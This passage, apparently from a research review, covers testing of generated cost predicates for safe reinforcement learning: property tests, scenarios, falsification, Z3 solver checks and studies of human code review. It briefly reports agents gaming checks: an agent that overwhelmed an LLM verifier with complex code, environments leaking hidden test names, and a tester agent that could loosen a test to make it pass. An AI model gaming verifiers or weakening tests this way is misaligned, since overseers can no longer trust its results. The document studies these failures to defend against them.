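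A language model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers reported a candidate only after reading and reproducing it themselves, so the low number of rejections doesn't show that the tests rarely raised false alarms. In another part of the study, they sampled 30 unfiltered failures and found that 9 were real bugs. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

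These rates depend on how many bugs the software has. Mature libraries have few bugs, so false properties cause a large share of the failures. A newly generated predicate is more likely to be wrong, and it needs perhaps a dozen properties. Someone who knows the rule can look at each shrunken counterexample and decide whether the code or the property is at fault.

Of the 180 reports, 156 concerned wrong results rather than crashes or hangs. This is encouraging for cost predicates, because most of their faults also raise no error. A cost predicate is also easy to observe, because every call returns its whole answer. Naziri and colleagues found some documented behaviour hard to test because the program's output didn't show it.

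They also describe how an agent's test can stop detecting a bug it has already found. In one session, the agent reported a failure in a function from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but the final version of its test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. An agent testing Push2 could likewise raise the minimum hazard distance to make a failing test pass. Keeping every reported failure and checking any change that narrows the generator would help catch this.

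### Properties from the rule text or from the code?

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta et al., 2026) compared two agents on 25 applications that other AI agents had built from written requirements. One agent wrote its properties from the code. The other wrote properties from the requirements before reading the code, then used the code to find inputs that might break those properties and to add more.

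The two agents found 169 different bugs. Both found 70 of them, only the agent that started from the requirements found another 56, and only the agent that used just the code found the other 43. So nearly 60% of the bugs turned up in only one set of tests. The requirements-based agent also needed fewer tests, 566 compared with 1,384. A language model decided which failures were real bugs, and the researchers confirmed its judgement on a sample of 25.

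Properties derived from the requirements tended to expose features that did not behave as described, while properties derived from the code more often exposed badly handled input. For cost predicates, the first kind of bug is the main concern.

One bug in a chat application shows why the source of a property matters even when both agents find the problem. The requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove another member of equal rank. The function that removed members followed this rule, but the one that displayed the "remove" button did not. Both agents noticed the contradiction, but the agent without the requirements proposed changing the correct function.

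The advantage was much smaller on PBT-Bench, where the agent that started from the documentation found 88% of 365 planted bugs and the other found 85%. Both agents had the documentation in this test, and it described individual functions rather than what users wanted. In an earlier experiment on the 25 applications, an agent that finalized all its properties before opening the code found fewer candidate bugs than one that worked from the code alone, which suggests that the code is still useful.

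The previous section recommended hiding the code from anyone who writes expected outputs. For property-based tests, it seems enough to hide it until the properties are written. The tester can then use the code to choose inputs. In Push2, the slice boundaries are a reason to place hazards in the first and last sectors, and the threshold is a reason to try distances close to 0.30 metres. If the model wrote 0.905 instead of 0.90, the boundary would move to 0.285 metres. Only 0.5% of the distances between 0 and 3 metres lie between the two boundaries, so 100 uniform draws of a single hazard's distance would miss the error about 61% of the time. If half the draws came from between 0.25 and 0.35 metres, the chance of missing it would fall below 0.1%.

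## Can scenarios and adversarial search find what other tests miss?

Unit tests check one state at a time, and most property-based tests compare two. A scenario test runs the predicate over a whole trajectory whose verdict people agree on, such as one in which a robot cuts across the corner of a hazard. In adversarial search, a program looks for a state on which the predicate gives a different result from some reference, and it uses each result to choose what to try next instead of following a fixed list of cases.

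### Trajectories with an agreed verdict

Three test scenarios suit Push2. In a near miss, the robot passes close to a hazard but stays outside it. In a brief crossing, it cuts across the edge of a hazard. In a forced entry, it can avoid a pillar only by driving through a hazard. The table gives invented distances to the nearest hazard at each step, in metres, and the total cost from the hazard clause under four predicates.

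| Scenario | Distances | Correct | 0.27 m instead of 0.30 m | Charges only for entering | PROCO's final version (0.45 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.50, 0.36, 0.31, 0.36, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Brief crossing | 0.50, 0.36, 0.28, 0.22, 0.28, 0.36, 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Forced entry | 0.40, 0.29, 0.28, 0.29, 0.40 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The test should compare every step, or at least the exact total. If it only required a nonzero cost for the brief crossing, both faulty predicates would pass. PROCO's version fails all three scenarios because of its deliberate margin.

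The forced entry tests the rule text as well as the code. Push2's rule has no exception for emergencies, so the correct cost is 3. If the rule's author thinks the robot did the right thing, the rule text needs an exception.

As with unit tests, observations recorded in the simulator are safer than hand-built ones, and one recording can produce many scenarios. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, tests its automatic verifier by altering correct action sequences in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong. For Push2, a tester could replay a safe recorded drive with a hazard moved onto the path, or with a distant hazard moved further away.

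Scenarios cover only the cases someone thought of. When researchers used the first version of the *Gaia2* verifier as a reward, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the language model that did part of the judging, and the model accepted wrong answers.

### Sanity checks on driving rewards

The best-known use of agreed verdicts is on hand-written rewards for self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 published papers. They studied ten of these closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. The main checks can be done without training an agent, using only the reward function and some arithmetic.

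One check compares a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Almost anyone would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for both trips under nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total.

Another check measures how much risk a reward function accepts. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip, and let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash. The function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

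$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose parking earns 0, a successful trip earns 10 and a crash costs 90. Then $p = 0.9$, which means nine successful trips for each crash. If a full trip is 1 km and a crash happens halfway, the function accepts one collision every 9.5 km. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

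| Check | Number examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of outcomes? | 19 | 13 clearly do, 2 arguably |
| Does it prefer a crash to a parked car? | 9 | 7 do |
| Does it accept more risk than a drunk teenager poses? | 9 | All 9 do |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 | All 8 did |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem specification? | 10 | 9 do |

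The last two rows are warnings, not proof of a fault. Knox and colleagues also looked for loopholes that trained agents had exploited and found no blatant ones, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them. Their other two checks are for missing parts of the reward and for redundant ones.

One objection is that a realistic crash penalty may teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training.

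A cost predicate avoids part of this problem, because constrained training tracks costs separately from reward, so extra progress can't make up for a crash. But the cost limit needs the same kind of check. If the limit is an average of 25 per episode and episodes last 1,000 steps, an agent can spend every step of one episode in 40 inside a hazard and still meet the limit exactly, provided it breaks no rule in the other 39. People might reject that behavior even if the predicate is perfect.

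### Finding a narrow error

Suppose the code uses 0.27 metres instead of the 0.30 in the rule text, so that the hazard threshold is a reading of 0.91 instead of 0.90. If the distance to the nearest hazard is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3 metres, the code is wrong on 0.03/3 = 1% of states. The chance that 100 random tests all miss the error is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. An agent that gets more reward by passing close to hazards may still find the error.

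Searching for the boundary takes far fewer tests. The code returns 1 with a hazard at 0 metres and 0 with a hazard at 3 metres, so its boundary lies between those distances. The search tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats.

| Call | Distance tried (m) | Code returns | Rule requires | Boundary of the code lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 1.500 |
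| 2 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 1 | 1 | 0.188 and 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.281 | 0 | 1 | Counterexample |

If the search continued, it would locate the boundary to within a millimetre after 12 calls. Anyone could then compare 0.27 with the number in the rule text, without needing a second program to supply the right answers.

The unit test at 0.29 metres would also have caught this error, because the tester knew from the rule text where to put it. The search is more useful when the code's boundary could be anywhere, or when the boundary should be the same in many situations. Repeating the search in all 16 radar sectors takes about 200 calls and would expose a blind sector or a threshold that is wrong in only one sector.

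Halving works only if the code has a single boundary along the line. If it flagged hazards below 0.30 metres but skipped a thin ring around 0.10, the search would probably never enter the ring. The code would violate the property that moving a hazard closer never turns 1 into 0, but random tests of that property could miss a thin enough ring.

### What should the predicate be compared with?

With several hazards, pillars and a speed all changing at once, there is no single line to search along. The search then needs a reference $c_{\text{ref}}$ that gives an answer on any state, and it looks for a state where

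$$\hat{c}(s) \ne c_{\text{ref}}(s)$$

One possible reference is the simulator's own cost, which uses the true positions of objects. Another is a second predicate written from the same rule text by another person or a different model, which is easy to get but may contain the same misreading of the rule. A third is the rule written as a logical formula for a solver.

A disagreement is a counterexample only if the reference is right, so a person has to decide which side is at fault.

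### Searching with a signed margin

The condition above is a poor guide for a search because it is false at both 2 metres and 0.31 metres, even though the second state is much closer to the error. Engineers who test cars and aircraft controllers solve this with a signed margin, a number that is positive when a requirement holds, negative when it fails, and larger in size the further the system is from the boundary.

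For the hazard clause, let $m(s)$ be the distance to the nearest hazard minus 0.30. The faulty code has its own margin $\hat{m}(s)$, the same distance minus 0.27. A missed violation needs $m < 0$ and $\hat{m} > 0$ at once, which happens exactly when

$$\rho(s) = \max\left(m(s),\, -\hat{m}(s)\right) < 0$$

At 2 metres $\rho$ is 1.70, at 0.40 metres it is 0.10, and at 0.28 metres it is −0.01, which is a counterexample. At 0.10 metres, on the other side of the counterexample, $\rho$ is back up to 0.17. The search can therefore reach the counterexample from either side by moving towards lower $\rho$. The search for wrongful flags uses the same formula with the signs swapped, and the value for a whole trajectory is the smallest $\rho$ over all steps.

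The code returns only 0 or 1, but when it consists of comparisons, a margin is easy to derive. Each comparison becomes a subtraction, "or" becomes the larger of two numbers and "and" becomes the smaller. The hazard and pillar test becomes `max(max(hazard) - 0.91, max(pillar) - 0.85)`, which is positive when the code flags the state. Xue and colleagues note that such a continuous measure is often unavailable in practice, so PROCO uses only two values, one for safe and one for unsafe. Many real sensors and labels do lack such a measure, but it can be derived from threshold code like theirs for Push2.

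The search itself is called falsification. Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo (2017), in *Causality-Aided Falsification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the system on one input and compute its score.
2. Use all the scores so far to guess an input with a lower one.
3. Run the system on that input. If the score is negative, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

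The procedure needs only inputs and scores, so the system can stay a black box. Most tools avoid methods that follow the score's slope, because the maximum and minimum operations put kinks in it. A search that finds no violations does not prove that none exist, because step 2 is a guess. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes falsification from verification, which proves that a requirement holds for every input, and from ordinary testing, which tries a selection of inputs.

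### How much better than random is a guided search?

The evidence comes from simulated machines rather than cost code. In one benchmark from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026), a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, a margin of −0.21.

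The car breaks the limit only if the driver does almost everything possible to make it go fast. Random search found no violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best tool from a 2025 competition needed 4.8 simulations on average. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model choose the inputs, it found a violation on the first simulation in every run. The model had information that the inputs were throttle and brake and that the requirement was about speed, so it could infer the answer before receiving any scores.

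Their method came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements. It found no violations on four, though its budget was only 100 simulations. On one requirement for a neural-network controller, it succeeded in one run out of ten, while random search succeeded in all ten and needed 39 simulations on average. Knowing what the inputs mean seems to help a great deal when common sense points to the violation, but it can mislead the search when the violation lies elsewhere. It would make sense to run both kinds of search on a cost predicate. Calling the code takes very little computation, so the number of attempts matters only when each one needs a simulated drive.

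The same benchmark contains a useful scenario for testing rules with a time window. In the first drive, the car passes 120 shortly after the 20-second window ends, so it breaks no rule. A predicate that ignored the window would flag the drive as a violation.

### Proving that no disagreement exists

For predicates made of thresholds, an SMT solver can replace the search. This is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) describes its two main parts. One works through the "and", "or" and "not" structure, and the other checks whether the remaining conditions, such as inequalities between numbers, are compatible.

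To compare a predicate with a rule, one gives the solver the condition that they disagree. If it finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the two agree on every state that the formulas describe. Here is the check for the hazard clause, using the solver Z3:

```python
from z3 import And, Or, Reals, Solver

metres = Reals(" ".join(f"h{i}" for i in range(16)))
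radar = [(3 - d) / 3 for d in metres]

rule = Or(*[d <= 0.30 for d in metres])
code = Or(*[r >= 0.91 for r in radar])

s = Solver()
s.add(*[And(0 <= d, d <= 3) for d in metres])
s.add(rule != code)
print(s.check())
```

Each variable is the distance to the nearest hazard in one sector. The program prints `sat`, meaning that a disagreement exists, and `s.model()` then gives 16 distances that produce it. If we change 0.91 to 0.90, it prints `unsat`, meaning that no combination of the 16 distances produces a disagreement, which no number of tests could show. Leaving one reading out of `code` gives `sat` again, so the check also detects the blind sector.

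The rule is in metres and the code uses radar readings, so the solver also checks the conversion. But it assumes the radar formula on the third line is correct. If both that formula and the code came from the faulty documentation page, the proof would succeed and the predicate would still fail in the simulator. The solver can't check the pillar clause until the rule's author replaces "very close" with a number.

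Translating the code into a formula is simple here because the code is only a list of comparisons. Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* that they know of no method for formally comparing Python functions, and no method can work for every program. Even with formulas, a solver may not reach an answer. The researchers used one to check whether 340 sets of rules about text could be satisfied, and it returned "unknown" on 56 of them under a five-second limit. The same could happen with the fireplace rule from the first section if its heat falls off exponentially.

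Chen and colleagues also measured how well a few good examples can test a checker. They had language models write checkers for rules such as "an email address contains exactly one @", then tested each one on five texts that obeyed the rule and five that broke it. For checkers written in the solver's language, they also tried to prove that the checker matched a hand-written reference. The share that passed the ten examples was close to the share that the solver proved correct, so for these rules ten examples were nearly as good as a proof. Ten examples would probably do worse on a continuous threshold, where two versions may differ only in a thin ring.

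### What does a disagreement mean?

The most relevant test of comparing two formal versions uses legal rules. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model translate Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, then translate each formula back into English and that English into logic again. Z3 checked whether the first and second formulas were equivalent, always in under a second. Depending on the model and the set of rules, 45% to 67% of the pairs were equivalent before any repair.

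One of the researchers then judged 25 of the first formulas without seeing the solver's result.

| Solver's result | Formulas judged | Faithful to the rule | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Not equivalent | 11 | 8 | 3 |

So agreement was a good sign, but most of the disagreements were false alarms about the first formula, because the error arose in a later translation. The sample was small and had a single judge. This suggests that an engineer testing a cost predicate should look at each counterexample before changing the code.

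The method can't detect when the first translation omits a condition, because the model writes the second version from the first. The tests in *Prose2Policy* have the same weakness.

Amrollahi and colleagues found 26 rules that none of the repairs fixed. The causes included nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions, and numerical limits that depend on another quantity. Cost rules can have all of these. For example, the speed limit in "Stay below 1 metre per second, or 0.3 if a person is within 2 metres" depends on the distance to a person. A second implementation would be worth the effort for such a rule, even if half of the disagreements came from errors in that second implementation.

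### States that the robot can't reach

A solver may return a counterexample that could never occur. For the code above, it might place a hazard in all 16 sectors, although Push2 has four hazards and each one raises at most three readings. An engineer can add this limit as another condition and run the solver again. Specifying which states the robot's motors and momentum allow is much harder.

One way to check whether a state is reachable is to try to steer the system to it. *NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) starts with a random run and measures how far it ends from the chosen state. A neural network trained on a few dozen earlier runs then estimates how to change the starting position to close the gap. The procedure repeats, typically about ten times. If it fails, the state may still be reachable. The test systems had between two and six variables, while a Push2 observation has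 76 numbers.

The alternative is to search over the robot's actions in the simulator, as in the car example, so that every counterexample comes with a drive that leads to it. But the trained agent may be more skilful than the search and reach states that the search can't. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI agents in many task environments, describes an audit of the environments before training began. The developers still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run, as increasingly capable agents ran into further problems. Some environments leaked the answers, for example by including the names of hidden tests in their feedback. The report doesn't separate faults that a better audit could have caught from those that only a capable agent would expose, and none of the faults were in cost code. Still, they are a reason to keep recording counterexamples after training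 starts.

### Cameras and long histories

If the predicate works on camera images, there is no simple formula for "within 0.3 metres", and a search over individual pixels mostly produces pictures that no camera would take. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, search over the scene instead. Their program varies properties such as the paths of other cars and the colours of objects, and a simulator generates the camera, lidar and radar data. The same search could test a cost predicate by comparing its answer from the images with the answer from the true positions. The results would mix errors in the predicate with errors in the object detector, so someone would have to separate them. They would also depend on how realistic the simulated sensors are.

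Rules about long histories cause a different problem. In an example from Akazaki and colleagues, each input is between −1 and 1, and a counter goes up by one if the input is within 0.2 of zero and resets to zero otherwise. The counter reaches 6 in six steps only if all six inputs fall within that range, which happens about once in 15,600 random attempts. A signed margin doesn't help much, because if the last input resets the counter, the final score is the same whatever the first five inputs were. The score then can't guide the search toward better values for those five.

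A cost rule such as "do not stay within 0.5 metres of a person for more than ten steps in a row" has the same structure. Akazaki and colleagues add intermediate goals, such as a count of 1 after the first step and 2 after the second, to reward early progress. Their results were preliminary. With a short predicate, the tester can often avoid the problem by setting the stored count to nine and testing only the last two steps. The tester also does a few complete runs to check that the count goes up properly.

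### Has anyone searched generated cost code?

No published system from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply falsification or solver-based search to generated reward or cost code. PROCO tests its functions on fixed recordings and doesn't search for new states. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses an adversary against learned reward models. One network learns to produce answers that get more reward than they should, and another learns to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal representations, which generated code doesn't have.

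An adversary for cost code would be easy to set up if the simulator has a trusted cost. One could train an agent whose only reward is 1 for each step on which the predicate's output differs from the simulator's cost. Trained against the predicate with the blind sector, the agent should learn to keep a hazard in that sector. Without a trusted cost, an engineer can still run the boundary search and the solver check, which need only the rule text and a correct description of the observation.

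## How well do people judge whether code matches a rule?

Most of the checks described so far need a person to decide whether a failed test points to a fault in the code or in the test. Some projects, such as Wang and colleagues' E2CFD, also have a person read the code before training. Experiments with logical formulas, ordinary software and reward functions give reasons to doubt that a careful reader would catch every mistake, even in a predicate of only a few lines like the one for Push2. None of the experiments described below tested people on cost predicates.

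Judging a predicate can mean any of three tasks:

- Reading the code for bugs. The reader looks for code that would be wrong under any rule, such as a variable that doesn't exist or a division by zero.
- Comparing the code with the rule. If the code contains `max(hazard) >= 0.85`, the reader has to convert the reading to 0.45 metres and notice that the rule text requires 0.3.
- Foreseeing what an agent will do. A reader who notices that `obs[-48:-33]` leaves out one radar sector has compared the code with the rule. It takes a further step to predict that the robot will turn until the hazard sits in that sector.

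A person can do well at one of these and badly at another, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

### Foreseeing what a formula allows

The most careful experiments on foresight come from formal specifications. Engineers sometimes write rules for robots in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Its two main operators are $\mathbf{G}$, "always during this period", and $\mathbf{F}$, "at some point during this period". Here is an invented example for a robot that has to reach a flag without coming within one square of an opponent:

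$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{distance to opponent} > 1) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(\text{at the flag})$$

The formula requires the robot to keep its distance from opponents for the first 20 steps and reach the flag within 30. Although it is easy to think of a good path that obeys the formula, a path that touches an opponent at step 25 also obeys it, so the formula doesn't guarantee a win.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed 62 adults small grid maps for a game of capture the flag, each with a formula that restricted how the blue team could move. Some maps had red opponents, which never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could obey it. After practising with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set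 of 60 and earned more money for more correct answers.

On average, participants judged 45% of the formulas correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants leaned towards approval. They were right more often than wrong on valid formulas, but the reverse was true for formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer with the same habit could imagine a hazard straight ahead, where the code works, and approve the predicate with the blind sector.

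Participants who reported more familiarity with formal methods scored only slightly better (the correlation was 0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident in their answers, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An expert's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to which predicates need rechecking.

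Siu and colleagues also presented some cases as the raw formula, some as an indented translation into plain English, and some as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but they weren't significantly more accurate with it. This suggests that the main difficulty was probably thinking through all the plans that a formula permits, rather than reading the symbols. Participants didn't make significantly more errors on longer or more deeply nested formulas, but all the formulas were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

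Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made some form of the claim that people can read temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Does it help to work through examples?

Making people check more actively might improve their judgments. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people and a simpler game, in which the player had to reach a target within 30 steps and avoid stationary opponents. Each person judged ten formulas, with only two possible answers for each.

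A control group only read the formulas. The other groups had to draw paths on the map before they could answer. Calling a formula valid required three paths that obeyed it and won, and calling it invalid required one path that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, the software also checked whether each path obeyed the formula.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the formula only | 62% | 20 minutes |
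| Drew paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Taking about twice as long improved accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and the differences were not statistically significant. These averages exclude eight people who gave up. The experiment lasted one session, and Hurley and colleagues point out that active learning may need longer to have an effect.

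The overall accuracy of 65% looks much better than the 45% in the earlier experiment, but guessing also pays better with two answers than with three. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share $k$ of the cases and guesses evenly among $n$ answers on the rest. Their expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

An accuracy of 45% with three possible answers gives $k \approx 0.18$, and 65% with two possible answers gives $k = 0.30$. These values are rough because people don't guess evenly, but they are low in both experiments.

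The tendency to approve did not clearly reappear in the second experiment, where accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the formula was valid. The bias may therefore depend on the set-up, so we can't assume it has a fixed size in reviews of cost code.

The drawn paths partly explain why examples helped so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the formula they were meant to obey. But on invalid formulas, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the formula. This makes sense, because someone can draw three winning paths and still overlook a losing one. A tester makes the same mistake by concluding that a predicate is correct because three unit tests pass.

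One participant took a more promising approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the target in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by automatically showing people borderline cases. For Push2, the signed margin from the previous section could select recorded drives in which the robot comes closest to a hazard while the code still returns 0. With the faulty threshold of 0.95, the reviewer might see a robot 0.16 metres from a hazard with a cost of 0, which the rule's author could reject without reading any code.

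A tool called STL Debugger generates examples from formulas so that users can see where a formula differs from what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using it to write definitions of dangerous traffic situations, and reports that it helped even people with a background in logic. That claim is based on the researchers' own experience, not on a measurement.

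### Is threshold code easier to judge than temporal logic?

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people on smaller tasks than foreseeing every possible plan. The rules were written in linear temporal logic, a related notation without numerical time windows. There were three kinds of question: translate a formula into English, translate English into a formula, and decide whether a given sequence of states obeys a formula. The study had four rounds over two years. Three rounds tested students in a logic course (90, 57 and 11 of them), and the other tested 29 researchers who had worked with the logic before.

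Both students and researchers made errors, most often when translating from English into logic. For example, one question asked for a formula meaning that a condition "holds after one or more steps". The answer is $\mathbf{X}(\mathbf{F}(x))$, where $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next state". $\mathbf{F}(x)$ alone would be wrong because it also counts the present state. According to Siu and colleagues, participants also accidentally dropped or added "always" and "eventually", but they tended to do well when translating from logic into English.

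With a generated cost predicate, the language model translates the English into code, and the human reviewer only has to read the result. This could help the reviewer if the pattern carries over. The reviewer could write down what the code forbids before seeing the rule text, then compare the two. For PROCO's final Push2 function, the reviewer would write "within 0.45 metres of a hazard or 0.60 metres of a pillar", which clearly differs from the rule.

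There are other reasons to expect Python threshold code to be easier to judge than temporal logic. The Push2 predicate looks at one state at a time, so the reader doesn't have to keep a whole path in mind. Each comparison contains a number that converts to a distance, and a reader who is unsure can run the function. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an older study by Greenman and colleagues and found that people in that study judged single sequences more accurately than Siu's participants judged all possible plans. This fits the idea, but the people in the older study had training in the logic and only two answers to choose from. None of these studies compared threshold code with temporal logic, so Python's advantage is still a conjecture.

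Python code can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a formula mentioned real-world things. A variable name could have the same effect. In the line `hazard = obs[-16:]`, the slice contains the box's readings, but a reader who trusts the name will assume it contains hazard readings. Although the line is simple, the reader has to look up the observation layout to find the fault.

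Any advantage of Python would also be mostly in comparing the code with the rule. Plain English did not make Siu and colleagues' participants significantly better at predicting a rule's consequences, and there is little reason to think Python would.

Breaking a long rule into parts may make it easier to understand. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) introduces a notation with several levels. Suppose robots must move item a first, then items b and c in either order. A standard formula nests six pick-up and put-down events inside one another. In the hierarchical version, a top line gives the order of the three deliveries, and a separate line for each delivery specifies picking up the item and then putting it down. Participants in the paper's user study understood complex tasks more easily in this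 form.

Python programmers can get a similar structure by writing one function per clause:

```python
def get_cost(obs):
    return int(near_hazard(obs) or touching_pillar(obs))
```

A reviewer can then check the "or" against the rule text first, then check each clause separately. This is simpler than the hierarchical logic in one respect, because substitution works with these two functions, while Luo and Liu warn that a reader can't interpret their top line just by substituting the lower lines into it.

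### How do developers review machine-written code?

Evidence from general software comes closer to everyday code review, where a developer opens a file and looks for problems. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage was labelled this way for only some of the participants.

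Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eyes jumped the same distance across the code with or without the label. Short jumps usually mean line-by-line reading, and long ones mean skimming. The participants therefore spent more time on the labelled code but did not read it in more detail, although many had said that they reviewed it more thoroughly.

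Fourteen of the 32 practitioners reported using the prompt. Seven of them treated it only as documentation that explained the code. The other seven treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they agreed. Reviewers of a generated predicate need to make the same comparison, because the prompt contains the rule text. Since only seven practitioners reported doing this without being asked, review instructions should explicitly ask reviewers to compare the code with the rule clause by clause.

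Twelve participants also applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted language models more expected few errors in the logic, so they concentrated on style and consistency. That would be a poor way to review a cost predicate, which can be tidy and still have the wrong threshold. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers shifted their attention from the code to its tests when a change appeared to come from a machine. If the Push2 suite lacks a test with the goal in range, a reviewer who relies on the suite will miss the goal fault too.

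Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files, such as wrong variables and wrong function calls, but did not measure how many the participants found. Earlier work they cite linked looking longer at faulty code to finding more bugs, but that doesn't establish that a label that makes people look longer also makes them find more bugs.

Other experiments do record which planted faults people find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), participants reviewed a change to five files without knowing that two of them contained planted defects. The researchers randomly chose which defect went in the first file and which went in the last, so they could separate the effect of a defect's position from how hard it is to see.

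*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several earlier experiments on what makes reviewers more effective. In one, 183 students each did five reviews, and a tool that turned reviewing into a game had no effect on quality. In another, 11 participants worked quickly and found more bugs when a tool showed them what else a change affected. These results suggest that reviewers benefit more from information about what the code does than from extra motivation, though the second experiment was very small.

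The same method would work for cost code. An experimenter could give reviewers the Push2 rule text, the observation layout and a predicate that is either correct or one of the mutants from the second section. Correct predicates are essential because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The experimenter should report both the detection rate on faulty predicates and the false alarm rate on correct ones, because accuracy alone can be misleading. If half of the predicates are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 50% of the time but catches no faults. If reviewers caught 80% of the faults in 60 independent reviews of faulty code, the true detection rate would probably be between about 70% and 90%.

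Asking people to choose between versions might also reduce their tendency to approve. Siu and colleagues recommend showing several specifications and asking which one is valid. For Push2, a reviewer could see hazard thresholds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 side by side and pick the one that matches 0.3 metres.

### Reward experts and the limits of trial and error

Reward code is also hard to judge because its effect depends on sums over time. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a very small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The designer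 chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Even so, 53% of the experts submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half also worked when they were in opposite corners. One expert gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers seem to be in a reasonable order. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps at the water, while going to the food risks getting −1 per step on the way back if it becomes thirsty and is still hungry.

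Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to judging states one at a time. Of the experts, 83% made comments that judged how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. Judging each state separately is the right way to review a cost predicate, because the code has to give the correct answer on each state. So these errors probably make reviewing a predicate look harder than it is. The habit is a problem when a reviewer tries to predict what the trained agent will do, because the cost limit applies to the total cost.

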